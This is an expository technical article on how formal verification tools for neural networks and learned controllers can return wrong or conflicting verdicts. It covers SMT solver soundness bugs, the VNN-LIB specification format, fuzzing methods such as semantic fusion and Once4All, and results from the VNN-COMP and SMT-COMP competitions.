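# Wrong and conflicting verdicts from the formal verification tools used on learned systems

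## What verification tools claim and how a verdict can be wrong

Formal verification means using a computer to help prove that a system has a stated property in every situation its specification allows. Chip designers and writers of critical software have used it for decades. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks and to controllers that learned their behaviour from data. Nobody wrote down the rules these systems follow, and reading their code explains little. Formal verification is attractive for aircraft and cars because a proof covers every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test.

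A verifier is a program that looks for a proof that a property holds. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and they contain programming errors and use rounded arithmetic. A verifier can therefore report that a property is proved when it is false, and two verifiers can give opposite answers to the same question.

For a network f that turns m numbers into n numbers, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write that question as follows, with P marking the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs:

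∀x ∈ ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The property holds if every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input x that satisfies P while f(x) fails Q, and the verdicts are named for the result of that search. UNSAT, short for unsatisfiable, means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. SAT means that one exists, so the property fails. A verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide. These names often confuse newcomers, because SAT sounds like a good result. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out its 2026 rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

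Three families of tool answer questions of this sort about learned systems.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any assignment of values can make a set of logical formulas true, where the formulas may involve numbers and other data types. In *Vehicle* (2025), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used such a solver to help prove that a simulated car stays on its road. The road is 6 units wide, a cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and a three-layer network picks the change in sideways velocity from the last two readings of a position sensor. The wind may shift by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor may be off by at most 0.25. A conventional proof, written in the proof assistant Agda, shows that the car never leaves the road if the network satisfies one condition. Whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre line, the network's output plus twice the current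 reading minus the previous one must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. The solver, Marabou, checks whether the trained network satisfies this condition. Marabou specialises in networks, so it also belongs to the second family of tools, and the border between the two families is loose.

The second family consists of dedicated neural network verifiers, which exploit the layered structure of a network. Their oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a possible collision course. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds, and produces five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. The benchmark has ten properties to verify, one of which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and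 approaching. When researchers first verified these properties, the runs took from seconds to days. At VNN-COMP 2026, each of the benchmark's 186 questions had a limit of 116 seconds.

A probabilistic model checker takes a Markov decision process, which is a model of step-by-step choices with random outcomes, and computes the probability or the expected cost of some event. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned, by trial and error, a route that crosses three wet patches, and it slips on each with probability 0.01. The learned policy settles every choice in the model, so only chance remains, and the probability of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.029701. The property "the robot slips with probability below 0.03" therefore holds, but only by a margin of about 0.0003. The tool reaches its verdict by comparing the computed probability with the limit, so an error of that size in the computed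 probability is enough to reverse the verdict.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The reasoning inside a network verifier fits on a few lines if the network is small enough. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons with the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y stays below 1.5. A person can quickly see that y is |x|, which never exceeds 1 here, so the property holds. To check this, a verifier can use only the weights and layers.

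The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which carries guaranteed ranges forward layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and each of h₁ and h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2]. y never leaves this interval, but the interval is loose because y could reach 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, and no single x produces that. Interval arithmetic does not track the connection between the two neurons. Since 2 is above 1.5, the verifier has no proof, and it has no counterexample either, so it should return "unknown".

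Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes the loss, because on each side one neuron outputs zero and the other is linear.

| Inputs considered | h₁ | h₂ | y | Is y < 1.5 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, no split | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | no |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | yes |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | yes |

The two cases cover every allowed input and the bound is good enough in both, so the verdict is UNSAT. Specialists call this alternation of bounding and splitting "branch and bound". Most leading verifiers work this way, as *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* observes, but they use sloping linear bounds, which are much tighter than plain intervals.

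Splitting on a neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases in the worst case, so 300 such neurons, the size of one ACAS Xu network, would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds rule out nearly all of them in practice, but deciding such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) concludes that a tool must either accept exponential running time in the worst case or use a faster approximation that sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds.

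A verifier is sound if it never returns a false UNSAT, meaning it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict, given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, and adding exhaustive splitting makes the method complete. Neither guarantee is very useful without the other. For example, a verifier that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but never proves anything.

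VNN-COMP 2026 gives an idea of what incompleteness costs. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that tries a quick search for counterexamples, then computes bounds, and never splits. It returned 544 UNSAT verdicts in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on the same kind of bounds but adds splitting and several refinements, and it returned 1,982. (Some of the gap has other causes, since SuperSimple produced results on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24.)

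Some tools give up soundness on purpose. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box, samples many inputs, searches from the most promising ones towards the extremes of the output, and returns UNSAT if the range it has found satisfies the property. Sampling underestimates the range of y, whereas interval bounds overestimate it, and a narrow spike between the sampled points goes unnoticed. Das fairly calls these UNSAT results "high-confidence but unsound", but they look the same in the results file as an UNSAT from a tool that has covered every case.

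### How a sound method yields a false UNSAT

A method can be sound on paper while the program fails to implement it correctly. The example network shows that a small error is enough. If the input range is widened to −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the network and the limit of 1.5 stay the same, the property becomes false, because x = −2 gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 2 and y = 2.

A verifier that splits on the sign of x should check both halves. On the positive half, y is at most 1, so the property holds. If a faulty loop stops there, or a faulty test marks the negative half as finished, the verifier returns UNSAT after proving only the positive half and misses the counterexamples, which are all in the negative half.

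A single wrong bound can also produce a false UNSAT verdict. Negating a range swaps its ends, so if x lies in [−2, 0], then −x lies in [0, 2]. If the programmer negates the two ends but forgets to swap them, the code stores 2 as the lower end of −x and 0 as the upper end. It then computes an upper bound of 0 for h₂, and from that an upper bound of 0 for y on the negative half, so it wrongly returns UNSAT.

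On the original range of −1 to 1, the property is true, and the buggy code proves it without splitting. The code takes −1 as the upper end of −x, which makes its upper bounds 0 for h₂ and 1 for y. The verdict happens to be right. Anyone comparing tools only on true properties would conclude that the buggy version was the better verifier, because it reaches the same verdict as the correct version with less work. Exposing an error that makes bounds too tight requires testing a false property.

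A false SAT is easier to catch, because a SAT verdict can come with a counterexample. If a verifier reports x = −2 as a counterexample, anyone can run the network on −2 and confirm that the output, y = 2, violates the property. The check takes one run of the network and doesn't require trusting the verifier or knowing how it works. If the output is acceptable, the verifier has returned a false SAT. The check is conclusive unless the output is within rounding distance of the limit.

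An UNSAT verdict can't be checked by running the network, because it covers every allowed input and there are too many to try. A computer could try every value of a single input, since the 32-bit numbers that most networks use include about two billion values between −1 and 1. But ACAS Xu has five inputs, and five inputs in that range allow more than 10⁴⁶ combinations. A reported violation can be checked by running its counterexample. When two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and accept its answer if and only if its counterexample is confirmed. The rule is sensible, but a false UNSAT goes undetected whenever no competitor finds the counterexample.

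A false UNSAT is more dangerous than a false SAT, which wastes some of an engineer's time. A false UNSAT can put a faulty controller into service with a supposed proof of its safety, and engineers cannot expose the error by running the network once, as they can with a false SAT.

### Four sources of error

The unswapped interval ends above are a coding mistake, the simplest way for a verdict to go wrong. A real case, this time involving SAT verdicts, occurred at VNN-COMP 2026. The new verifier Agate submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

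Rounding can make a verdict wrong even when the code follows the method. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6, so whether the sum exceeds a limit of 0.6 depends on the order of the additions.

A correct verdict about the verified system may not hold for the deployed one if the two differ. Engineers train a network in one software framework, then translate it into ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the file format that verifiers read. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this translation is largely manual and unverified, yet most publications assume that a guarantee about the ONNX file also holds for the original network. The software that runs the deployed network may also restructure it for speed, for example by fusing two layers into one.

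Lastly, the verifier may check the wrong specification, either because the person who wrote the query made a mistake or because the tool interpreted the file differently than they intended. If the limit on the example network's output should be 0.5 but the file contains 1.5, a flawless verifier returns UNSAT even though the output can reach 1.

Coding mistakes and rounding can make a verifier return a wrong answer to the question it was given. In principle, rechecking the proof can catch these errors, for instance by having a separate, simpler program check a proof certificate, which is a record of the argument. Rechecking doesn't catch a mismatch or a misreading, because every step of the proof may be correct even though the result answers a different question.

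### Misread specifications and the VNN-LIB format

Until 2020 each verifier had its own input format. The community then settled on VNN-LIB, a small text language for properties, borrowed from the one that SMT solvers use. A query goes to the verifier together with an ONNX file containing the network. In version 1.0, variables starting with X stand for the network's inputs and those starting with Y for its outputs, and the query for the example network comes down to three lines:

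```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

The file describes the counterexample, so its last line negates the property, and "y is below 1.5" becomes "y is at least 1.5". People who write such files directly must negate the property by hand and can make mistakes, for example at the boundary. Suppose the property is that y stays below 1, which is false because x = 1 gives y = 1. The correct query is y >= 1. If the person writes > instead of >=, or a parser confuses the two, the verdict will be a false UNSAT. Real tools can have trouble with this distinction. When David Shriver submitted Agate in 2026, its parser did not support strict inequalities.

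Realistic queries are harder to proofread. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness for an image classifier, which means that small changes to an image should change the output only slightly. The definition takes one line of mathematics, but the VNN-LIB file runs to a couple of thousand lines. The inequality for the simulated car is much shorter but still awkward. It has an upper and a lower limit, so its negation splits into two queries, and the network satisfies the specification only if both return UNSAT. Forgetting to submit one would leave half of the property unproved. The network also takes sensor readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so the limits of ±3.25 appear in the queries as 0.09375 and 0.90625, and one of the two conditions on the output is 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Few people would spot a wrong digit there. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle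 largely for this reason. It lets the user state the property once, in metres, and a compiler derives the queries.

Translation can also produce spurious violations. A yes-or-no input becomes 1.0 or 0.0, but specifications commonly allow every value from 0 to 1 because listing the two permitted values separately slows verification. A verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value that has no meaning in the system the network is part of.

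All this assumes that a query's author and the tool agree on what the query means, which was uncertain for VNN-LIB 1.0. The standard had no formal syntax, and every team wrote its own parser. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), solvers ended up with "mutually incompatible variants" of the language. Working code served as the definition instead. The developers of *vnnlib*, a Python package for reading the files, said it should accept everything that an example parser from the competition accepted, and more. Version 1.0 also lacked a semantics, meaning a rule that fixes which mathematical problem a given file poses, and it had no way to state whether a query concerned real numbers or the rounded ones that networks compute with.

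Version 1.0 of the specification language also could not express some properties directly. A query covers a single network with one input and one output, so authors with other needs moved part of the property into the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, about a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, the acceptable output depends on the input, so the proposers added an extra linear layer and a connection that copies the input to the output side. Others merge several networks into one file. With these workarounds, the verifier analyses a network that nobody deploys, which is a mismatch of the kind described earlier.

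Roy and colleagues document the incompatible variants but report no wrong verdict that resulted from them. The ambiguity of version 1.0 is best regarded as a known hazard whose harm nobody has measured. That harm would also be hard to measure, because a misread query, like any other bug, shows up as a verdict that differs from another tool's.

The replacement is VNN-LIB 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, and ready-made parsers in several programming languages save each team from writing its own. A query now opens with a line giving the version of the standard, then declares the network and the type of its numbers before it comes to the assertions. After the version line, the query for the example network reads:

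```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

If the query used the type `float32` instead of `real`, it would concern the network in 32-bit arithmetic. Many existing verifiers reason about real numbers whatever the file format, and Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them. Writing `real` explicitly allows the verifier to idealise the arithmetic, and whoever writes the query accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. The new standard also defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, which checks it for internal consistency.

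VNN-COMP adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026. Every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 specification, but tools used the 1.0 file when they met a construct they could not handle. The organisers plan to complete the move the following year. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate ONNX file, so its meaning depends on what that file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes the convolution operator, the basic building block of image networks, in a single sentence, which says that the operator consumes an input and a filter and computes the output. No query language can fix this alone. VNN-LIB 2.0 lists what a definition of the network format would have to supply and leaves the entries open. A working group set out in 2024 to fill them in for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

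## Soundness bugs in SMT solvers

VNN-LIB's notation comes from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. SMT-LIB has formal semantics, which ONNX still lacks, so if two SMT solvers give opposite answers to the same formula, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement can't be due to an ambiguous file. Researchers have tested these solvers with random formulas since at least 2009, so there is a long record of their wrong verdicts.

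### How an SMT solver reaches its answer

In most SMT solvers, a rewriter first simplifies the formula. A Boolean search, like those used to solve pure true-or-false puzzles, then chooses among the formula's either-or options. Theory solvers, one for each type of data, check whether any numbers, strings or other values fit that choice.

The small network from the previous section shows how the parts work together. With inputs from −2 to 1, its output h₁ + h₂ can reach 2, so a query that asks for an output of at least 1.5 should return SAT. Each neuron offers a choice:

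h₁ = x (with x ≥ 0) or h₁ = 0 (with x ≤ 0)
h₂ = −x (with x ≤ 0) or h₂ = 0 (with x ≥ 0)

Suppose the search starts with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0. The theory solver for linear arithmetic finds that 0 + 0 ≥ 1.5 is impossible and returns the set of conflicting constraints, called an explanation. The search records that h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0 can't hold together and never tries that pair again. It keeps h₁ = 0 and switches to h₂ = −x. The constraint is now −x ≥ 1.5, and the theory solver finds the solution x = −2, so the verdict is SAT.

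If a bug drops h₂ = 0 from the explanation, the search records that h₁ = 0 is impossible whatever the value of h₂. That leaves h₁ = x, which fails with h₂ = 0 because x never exceeds 1, and with h₂ = −x because the sum is then 0. The solver therefore returns a false UNSAT. Solvers owe much of their speed to short explanations, which rule out many cases at once. Programmers therefore work hard to shorten them, and removing one constraint too many causes this kind of error.

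Errors in the rewriter are harder to notice, because everything after it works correctly on the wrong formula. One tempting rule replaces y · (x / y) with x. In SMT-LIB, division by zero is legal and its result can be any number, so the rule fails at y = 0. Take the formula

y = 0 ∧ y · (x / y) ≠ x

The values y = 0 and x = 1 satisfy the formula, since 0 times any number is 0. The faulty rule turns the second half into x ≠ x, so the solver returns UNSAT before the search begins. A mature solver has hundreds of rewriting rules, and many have exceptions like this.

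Each theory has its own rules and solver, and a theory with few users gets few bug reports. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) describes a bug in cvc5, one of the two leading general-purpose solvers along with Microsoft Research's Z3. The formula used cvc5's theory of sequences to compare the length of a reversed sequence with the element at position 0 divided by 0 of an empty sequence. cvc5 could not reduce a term to a constant and wrongly rejected a valid solution. Its developers noted that the bug appeared only if the formula also contained the phrase "there is an integer f such that", although f occurred nowhere else. Adding the phrase made the solver follow a different path in its code. There are so many such paths that testing each theory separately isn't enough.

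### SMT solvers in the checking of learned systems

ReLU networks fit the scheme above, but an ordinary SMT solver handles them poorly because it may have to work through the choices neuron by neuron. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, which adds a rule for ReLU neurons to the simplex method, the usual theory solver for linear arithmetic. Reluplex allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, tries to repair it later, and splits on the neuron only if the repairs keep failing. Its successor is Marabou, the solver behind the simulated car in the previous section. Both tools use methods from SMT solvers, but they have their own code and accept only a narrow class of formulas, without strings, arrays or quantifiers. Marabou has had its own bugs, but a bug in Z3's string rules can't affect it.

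Some neural network verifiers also use Z3. DLV, an early verifier for image classifiers, used it to search for small changes to an image that alter the label.

Work on learned controllers relies more on general-purpose solvers. To show that a controller brings a system to rest, an engineer can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls whenever the system moves. A barrier function is used to show safety, by defining a boundary between safe and unsafe states that the system can never cross. Researchers now train small networks to serve as these functions. A training program proposes a candidate, and Z3 or another solver, dReal, searches for a state where one of the conditions fails. The program adds any such state to its training data and repeats the process until the solver returns UNSAT.

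A false SAT wastes only one round of this loop, but a false UNSAT ends the loop and makes the faulty candidate the final result. Each extra candidate adds another chance of a false UNSAT.

Z3 can decide formulas over the real numbers exactly if their functions are polynomials. No algorithm can decide all such formulas if they may also include sines, and the exponentials in the tanh function, which many networks use, are hardly easier. dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke presented in 2013, avoids this problem with a tolerance δ, a small positive number that the user picks. If every variable has a bounded range, dReal always returns one of two answers. UNSAT means that the formula has no solution, as with other solvers. δ-SAT means that the formula has a solution when every constraint is allowed to miss by up to δ.

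The system dx/dt = −x has a valid Lyapunov function, V = x², because V changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. To check this, the solver looks for a state between 0.01 and 1 at which V fails to fall, meaning −2x² ≥ 0, and there is none. With δ = 0.001, however, the condition loosens to −2x² ≥ −0.001, which every x from 0.01 to about 0.022 satisfies. dReal may therefore return δ-SAT, which is correct by dReal's own definition.

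A δ-SAT result does not guarantee that a counterexample exists, even nearby, because δ limits the error in the inequality and not the distance between states. Where a function is nearly flat, a tiny δ can cover states far from any violation. The engineer can lower δ, which makes runs longer, or evaluate the original condition at the reported state. Around the resting point, the condition is too close to equality for either remedy to help much, so researchers usually exclude a small region there from the proof. The tolerance does not apply to dReal's UNSAT results, so it cannot hide a violation, but those results still depend on the program being correct.

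### Formulas with a known answer

To detect a solver's mistake, a tester needs to know the correct answer. This is difficult in fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs. Random formulas are easy to generate, but the tester doesn't know whether they are satisfiable and can't rely on the solver under test to find out.

Semantic fusion avoids the problem by joining two formulas whose answers are known and agree. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to fuzzing, explains it with two satisfiable formulas:

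x > 0 ∧ x > 1
y < 0 ∧ y < 1

They share no variables, so both can hold together. The fuzzer now introduces a variable z to stand for x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. One possible result is:

(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

The two halves are now linked, but the formula must still be satisfiable. For example, x = 2 and y = −1 satisfy both original formulas and give z = 1, so the four parts of the fused formula become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, which are all true. A solver that returns UNSAT is therefore wrong, and this can be established without a second solver.

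For unsatisfiable formulas the fuzzer joins the two with "or" and adds the equation for z. From x > 1 ∧ x < 0 and y > 2 ∧ y < 1 it might build:

z = x + y ∧ ((x > 1 ∧ z − y < 0) ∨ (z − x > 2 ∧ y < 1))

Without the equation z = x + y, the values x = 2, y = 5 and z = 0 would satisfy this formula, since 2 > 1 and −5 < 0. With the equation, z − y equals x and z − x equals y, so each half is contradictory and a solver that returns SAT is wrong. Unsatisfiable starting formulas therefore expose false SATs, and satisfiable ones expose false UNSATs.

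Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su introduced semantic fusion in 2020 with a tool called YinYang. In four months, it found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, and 29 of them were soundness bugs. STORM, published the same year by Muhammad Numair Mansur and colleagues, solves a starting formula, records which of its parts are true under the solution, and assembles new formulas that the same solution must satisfy. In seven mature solvers, it found 29 previously unknown bugs that lead to unsound results.

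Another method is to rewrite a formula without changing its meaning and check that the solver returns the same verdict. For example, a fuzzer can turn x > 1 into ¬(x ≤ 1) or 2x > 2. The tester doesn't need to know which verdict is correct. Donaldson used this principle to test compilers for graphics chips, where two programs with the same meaning should draw the same picture. The method misses any bug that produces the same wrong result for the original and the variant.

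Differential testing compares solvers with one another, most often Z3 with cvc5. It works on any formula that both accept, so the fuzzer can make changes with unpredictable effects, such as replacing < with ≥. But it misses mistakes that both solvers make, and it can't test features that only one solver supports.

### Once4All

Once4All uses differential testing but generates its formulas in a new way. Hand-written generators fall behind as solvers gain new theories. Language models can write formulas directly, but about half of these are invalid, and running the model for every test takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues instead used GPT-4 once for each theory, to turn the theory's documentation into a grammar and then write a Python program that generates random true-or-false statements obeying that grammar. Z3 and cvc5 tried to parse 20 samples from each program, and GPT-4 used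 their error messages to repair the program in up to ten rounds. In difficult theories such as finite fields, often fewer than 30% of the samples were valid at first, but more than 80% were after the repairs.

Once4All uses no language model during testing. It takes an existing formula, removes some of its basic statements and fills the gaps with newly generated ones, reusing the old variables where the types match. In one example, the existing formula requires an integer T either to equal 0 or to be less than 1. Once4All replaces both conditions, so the new formula requires either that the remainder of T after division by 3 be divisible by 3 or that a certain string be empty. A formula much like this one crashed cvc5. A variant of Once4All that used the generators alone, without the structure of existing formulas, reached less of the solvers' code and found only some of the bugs.

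The existing formulas came from a collection of about 3,700 from the solvers' issue trackers that had triggered bugs in the past. Sun and colleagues first removed any that still triggered bugs. They ran the new formulas on the latest development versions of Z3 and cvc5, with a ten-second limit per formula and mostly default settings. If a formula used a feature that only one solver supports, Once4All compared different versions of that solver. This comparison can't reveal a wrong verdict that all of those versions share.

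When one solver returned SAT and the other UNSAT, Once4All evaluated the formula on the model, which is the list of values that comes with a SAT answer. If the values satisfied the formula, the UNSAT answer was wrong. If they didn't, the solver that returned SAT had an "invalid model" bug.

About ten million test formulas yielded 727 that triggered a bug, and sorting reduced these to 45 reports.

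| Solver | Soundness bugs | Invalid models | Crashes | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 27 |
| cvc5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Both | 4 | 6 | 35 | 45 |

The developers confirmed 43 of the 45 reported bugs and had fixed 40 when the paper appeared. The other two reports, both about Z3, were duplicates. The table covers all 45 reports, including the duplicates, so there may be fewer than four distinct soundness bugs. Sun and colleagues also use "soundness bug" more broadly than the previous section does, counting a wrong verdict in either direction, and they do not say how many of the four were false UNSATs.

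An invalid model is less dangerous than a wrong verdict, because evaluating the formula under the model exposes the error. One bug that produced invalid models affected finite fields, a form of arithmetic on a limited set of numbers, which cvc5 has supported since 2022. One finite field operator reads a list of digits as a binary number with the lowest digit first, so x followed by 1 stands for x + 2. The code added constant digits without their multipliers, so it treated this as x + 1. A test suite for a popular theory would probably catch this kind of mistake within days.

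Soundness bugs made up 29 of YinYang's 45 bugs and at most 4 of Once4All's. Five years of fuzzing between the two campaigns probably removed many of the easier soundness bugs. But the campaigns tested different features with different methods, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the solvers have improved.

### Wrong answers at SMT-COMP

The annual SMT solver competition, SMT-COMP, gives a better idea of how often solvers are wrong, since it prefers benchmarks from real applications and publishes how many it used. *SMT-COMP 2023* (Bromberger, Hoenicke and Bobot, 2023) reports that the solvers disagreed on 300 of 227,938 benchmarks that year, or 0.13%. Nobody knew the correct answer beforehand for 50,411 of the benchmarks. If all the disagreements were in this group, the solvers disagreed on 0.6% of it.

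The organisers resolved the disagreements by hand, and the solvers' developers confirmed the errors. Ten solvers had soundness problems, in a competition with 25 teams, but very few benchmarks revealed them. In one of the ten, Bitwuzla, the only fault was in printing a supplementary output.

More recent results appear to contain fewer errors. In SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), five solvers attempted up to 4,426 benchmarks and none received an error score. UltimateEliminator+MathSAT solved none, so it could not have given a wrong answer, but the other four returned 3,497 verdicts in total. In a larger division, *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), the winner, cvc5, answered 6,722 of 10,232 benchmarks without an error. Z3-Noodler, a string solver, was among the ten with soundness problems in 2023, but it won SMT-COMP's *QF_Strings (Single Query Track)* (2024)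 with 32,195 answers and no errors.

These zeros are weaker evidence of soundness than they seem. Bromberger and colleagues call the penalty for errors "draconian", and the leading rows show zeros partly because a solver with a wrong answer rarely stays near the top of a table. The treatment of benchmarks with unknown answers matters even more. According to Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, any definite verdict on such a benchmark counts as correct. If two solvers with otherwise clean records disagree on one, the organisers remove it from the results. This is fair to the contestants, since nobody can say who was right, but it means a solver can give wrong verdicts and still have an error score of 0. The list of rule changes for 2026 doesn't mention this rule, so it presumably applied to the 2025 tables too.

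The SAT Competition, which is for pure Boolean solvers, accepts an UNSAT answer only if the solver also supplies a proof that passes a separate check (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). SMT-COMP has no such requirement, though some entrants check their own answers. SMTInterpol (2026) verifies its proofs and models before it reports a verdict, except for SAT answers to formulas with quantifiers.

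Disagreements also persist in neighbouring fields. Horn clauses are a related kind of formula common in program verification, and CHC-COMP (2026), a competition for Horn clause solvers, reported around 20 tasks on which its solvers seemed to disagree.

### What a bug count says about ordinary use

A solver's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, can't be calculated from its bug count, because a single defect might cause a wrong answer to every tenth query or to none that anyone will ever ask. Once4All found 727 bug-triggering formulas in ten million tests, or about one in 14,000. This isn't an error rate for ordinary use, because most of the bugs behind those formulas were crashes and the formulas were derived from ones that had broken a solver before. Once4All also tested development versions, and most of the bugs it found never reached a release, although three in Z3 had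 gone unnoticed for more than six years.

A low bug count also does not show that a solver is reliable. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on the state of the program, including how much it has already been fuzzed, as on the quality of the fuzzer. In a 24-hour comparison, Once4All reached more of the solvers' code than the other fuzzers did, but still less than half of it in most measurements. Bug counts also combine different kinds of harm. Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025), in *ELFUZZ*, fuzzed cvc5 for 14 days and found five new bugs, three of which an attacker could exploit. These are serious for anyone who runs cvc5 on untrusted files, but they provide little evidence about wrong verdicts.

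Donaldson has helped to find bugs in several verification tools and is still "not fully sold" on how dangerous such bugs are. The industrial complaints he collects concern lost proofs. At Amazon Web Services, for example, engineers using Dafny, a programming language that relies on an SMT solver, saw verified code stop passing after small, seemingly unrelated edits. Such failures waste time but don't endanger anyone. His doubt is reasonable for most software, where a bug in the solver and a bug in the program would have to coincide to do harm. It is less reasonable for a learned Lyapunov function, because the training loop keeps proposing candidates until the solver accepts one, and it may accept one because of a bug. Complaints are also a poor guide to false UNSATs, because engineers notice when a proof fails but have no reason to recheck one that succeeds.

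Most of the theories with known bugs are not ones that learned systems need. Eleven of the bugs Once4All found involved new or solver-specific theories, such as finite fields and sets, which queries about neural networks do not use. Sun and colleagues do not break down the four soundness bugs by theory, so some of them may concern ordinary arithmetic.

SMT-COMP sorts its benchmarks into logics, each allowing certain kinds of data and operations, so its results can be compared more closely with the problems learned systems pose. A ReLU network requires linear arithmetic on real numbers, on which three leading solvers made no errors in SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025). Polynomial Lyapunov conditions need nonlinear arithmetic, and the two leaders in SMT-COMP's *qf nra model validation* (2025) also made no errors. The nearest match for the rounded numbers that deployed networks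 use is SMT-COMP's *QF_FPLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), which mixes floating-point and real arithmetic.

| Question about a learned system | Logic | Disagreements in 2023 | Errors by leading solvers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network over real numbers | QF_LRA | none listed | 0 on 497 benchmarks |
| Polynomial Lyapunov or barrier condition | QF_NRA | yes | 0 on 2,777 benchmarks |
| Network in floating-point arithmetic | QF_FP | yes | 0 on 55 benchmarks (QF_FPLRA) |

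The row for ReLU networks is the most reassuring. Every benchmark in the model validation track is satisfiable, so the track directly tests for false UNSATs, and the winner, OpenSMT, answered 483 of the 497 without one. But zero errors in 483 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and that bound holds only if the benchmarks resemble the queries an engineer would ask. Nonlinear and floating-point arithmetic both produced disagreements in 2023, so solver verdicts on a learned Lyapunov function are less trustworthy than those on a ReLU network.

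Little of this evidence applies to the specialised tools. Once4All tested only Z3 and cvc5, so its bug count is not evidence about dReal. Reluplex and Marabou have their own code for ReLU neurons, and most other network verifiers are not based on SMT solvers. Finding out how often these tools are wrong requires testing them on networks.

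## Testing neural network verifiers on problems with known answers

Testers of SMT solvers can build formulas whose correct verdict they know. Known verdicts are scarcer for neural networks, because often no tool can settle the queries that test a verifier hardest. Researchers have therefore started to build networks for which they know the correct verdict in advance. Some plant a counterexample in the network, and others design the network so that a short proof rules counterexamples out. The bugs these tests can find depend on how verifiers compute bounds and split cases.

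### Linear bounds and their rules

Interval bounds keep two numbers for each neuron, its lowest and highest values. Linear bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN and most other leading tools, also keeps two formulas. In the DeepPoly variant, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes it, these are a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in other neurons. The expressions preserve the connections between neurons that intervals lose.

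Each type of layer needs its own rule for producing these bounds. A layer that computes weighted sums is already linear, so its rule is exact. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases. If l is at least 0, the output is z. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. If the range crosses zero, the neuron is "unstable", and the rule encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

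αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

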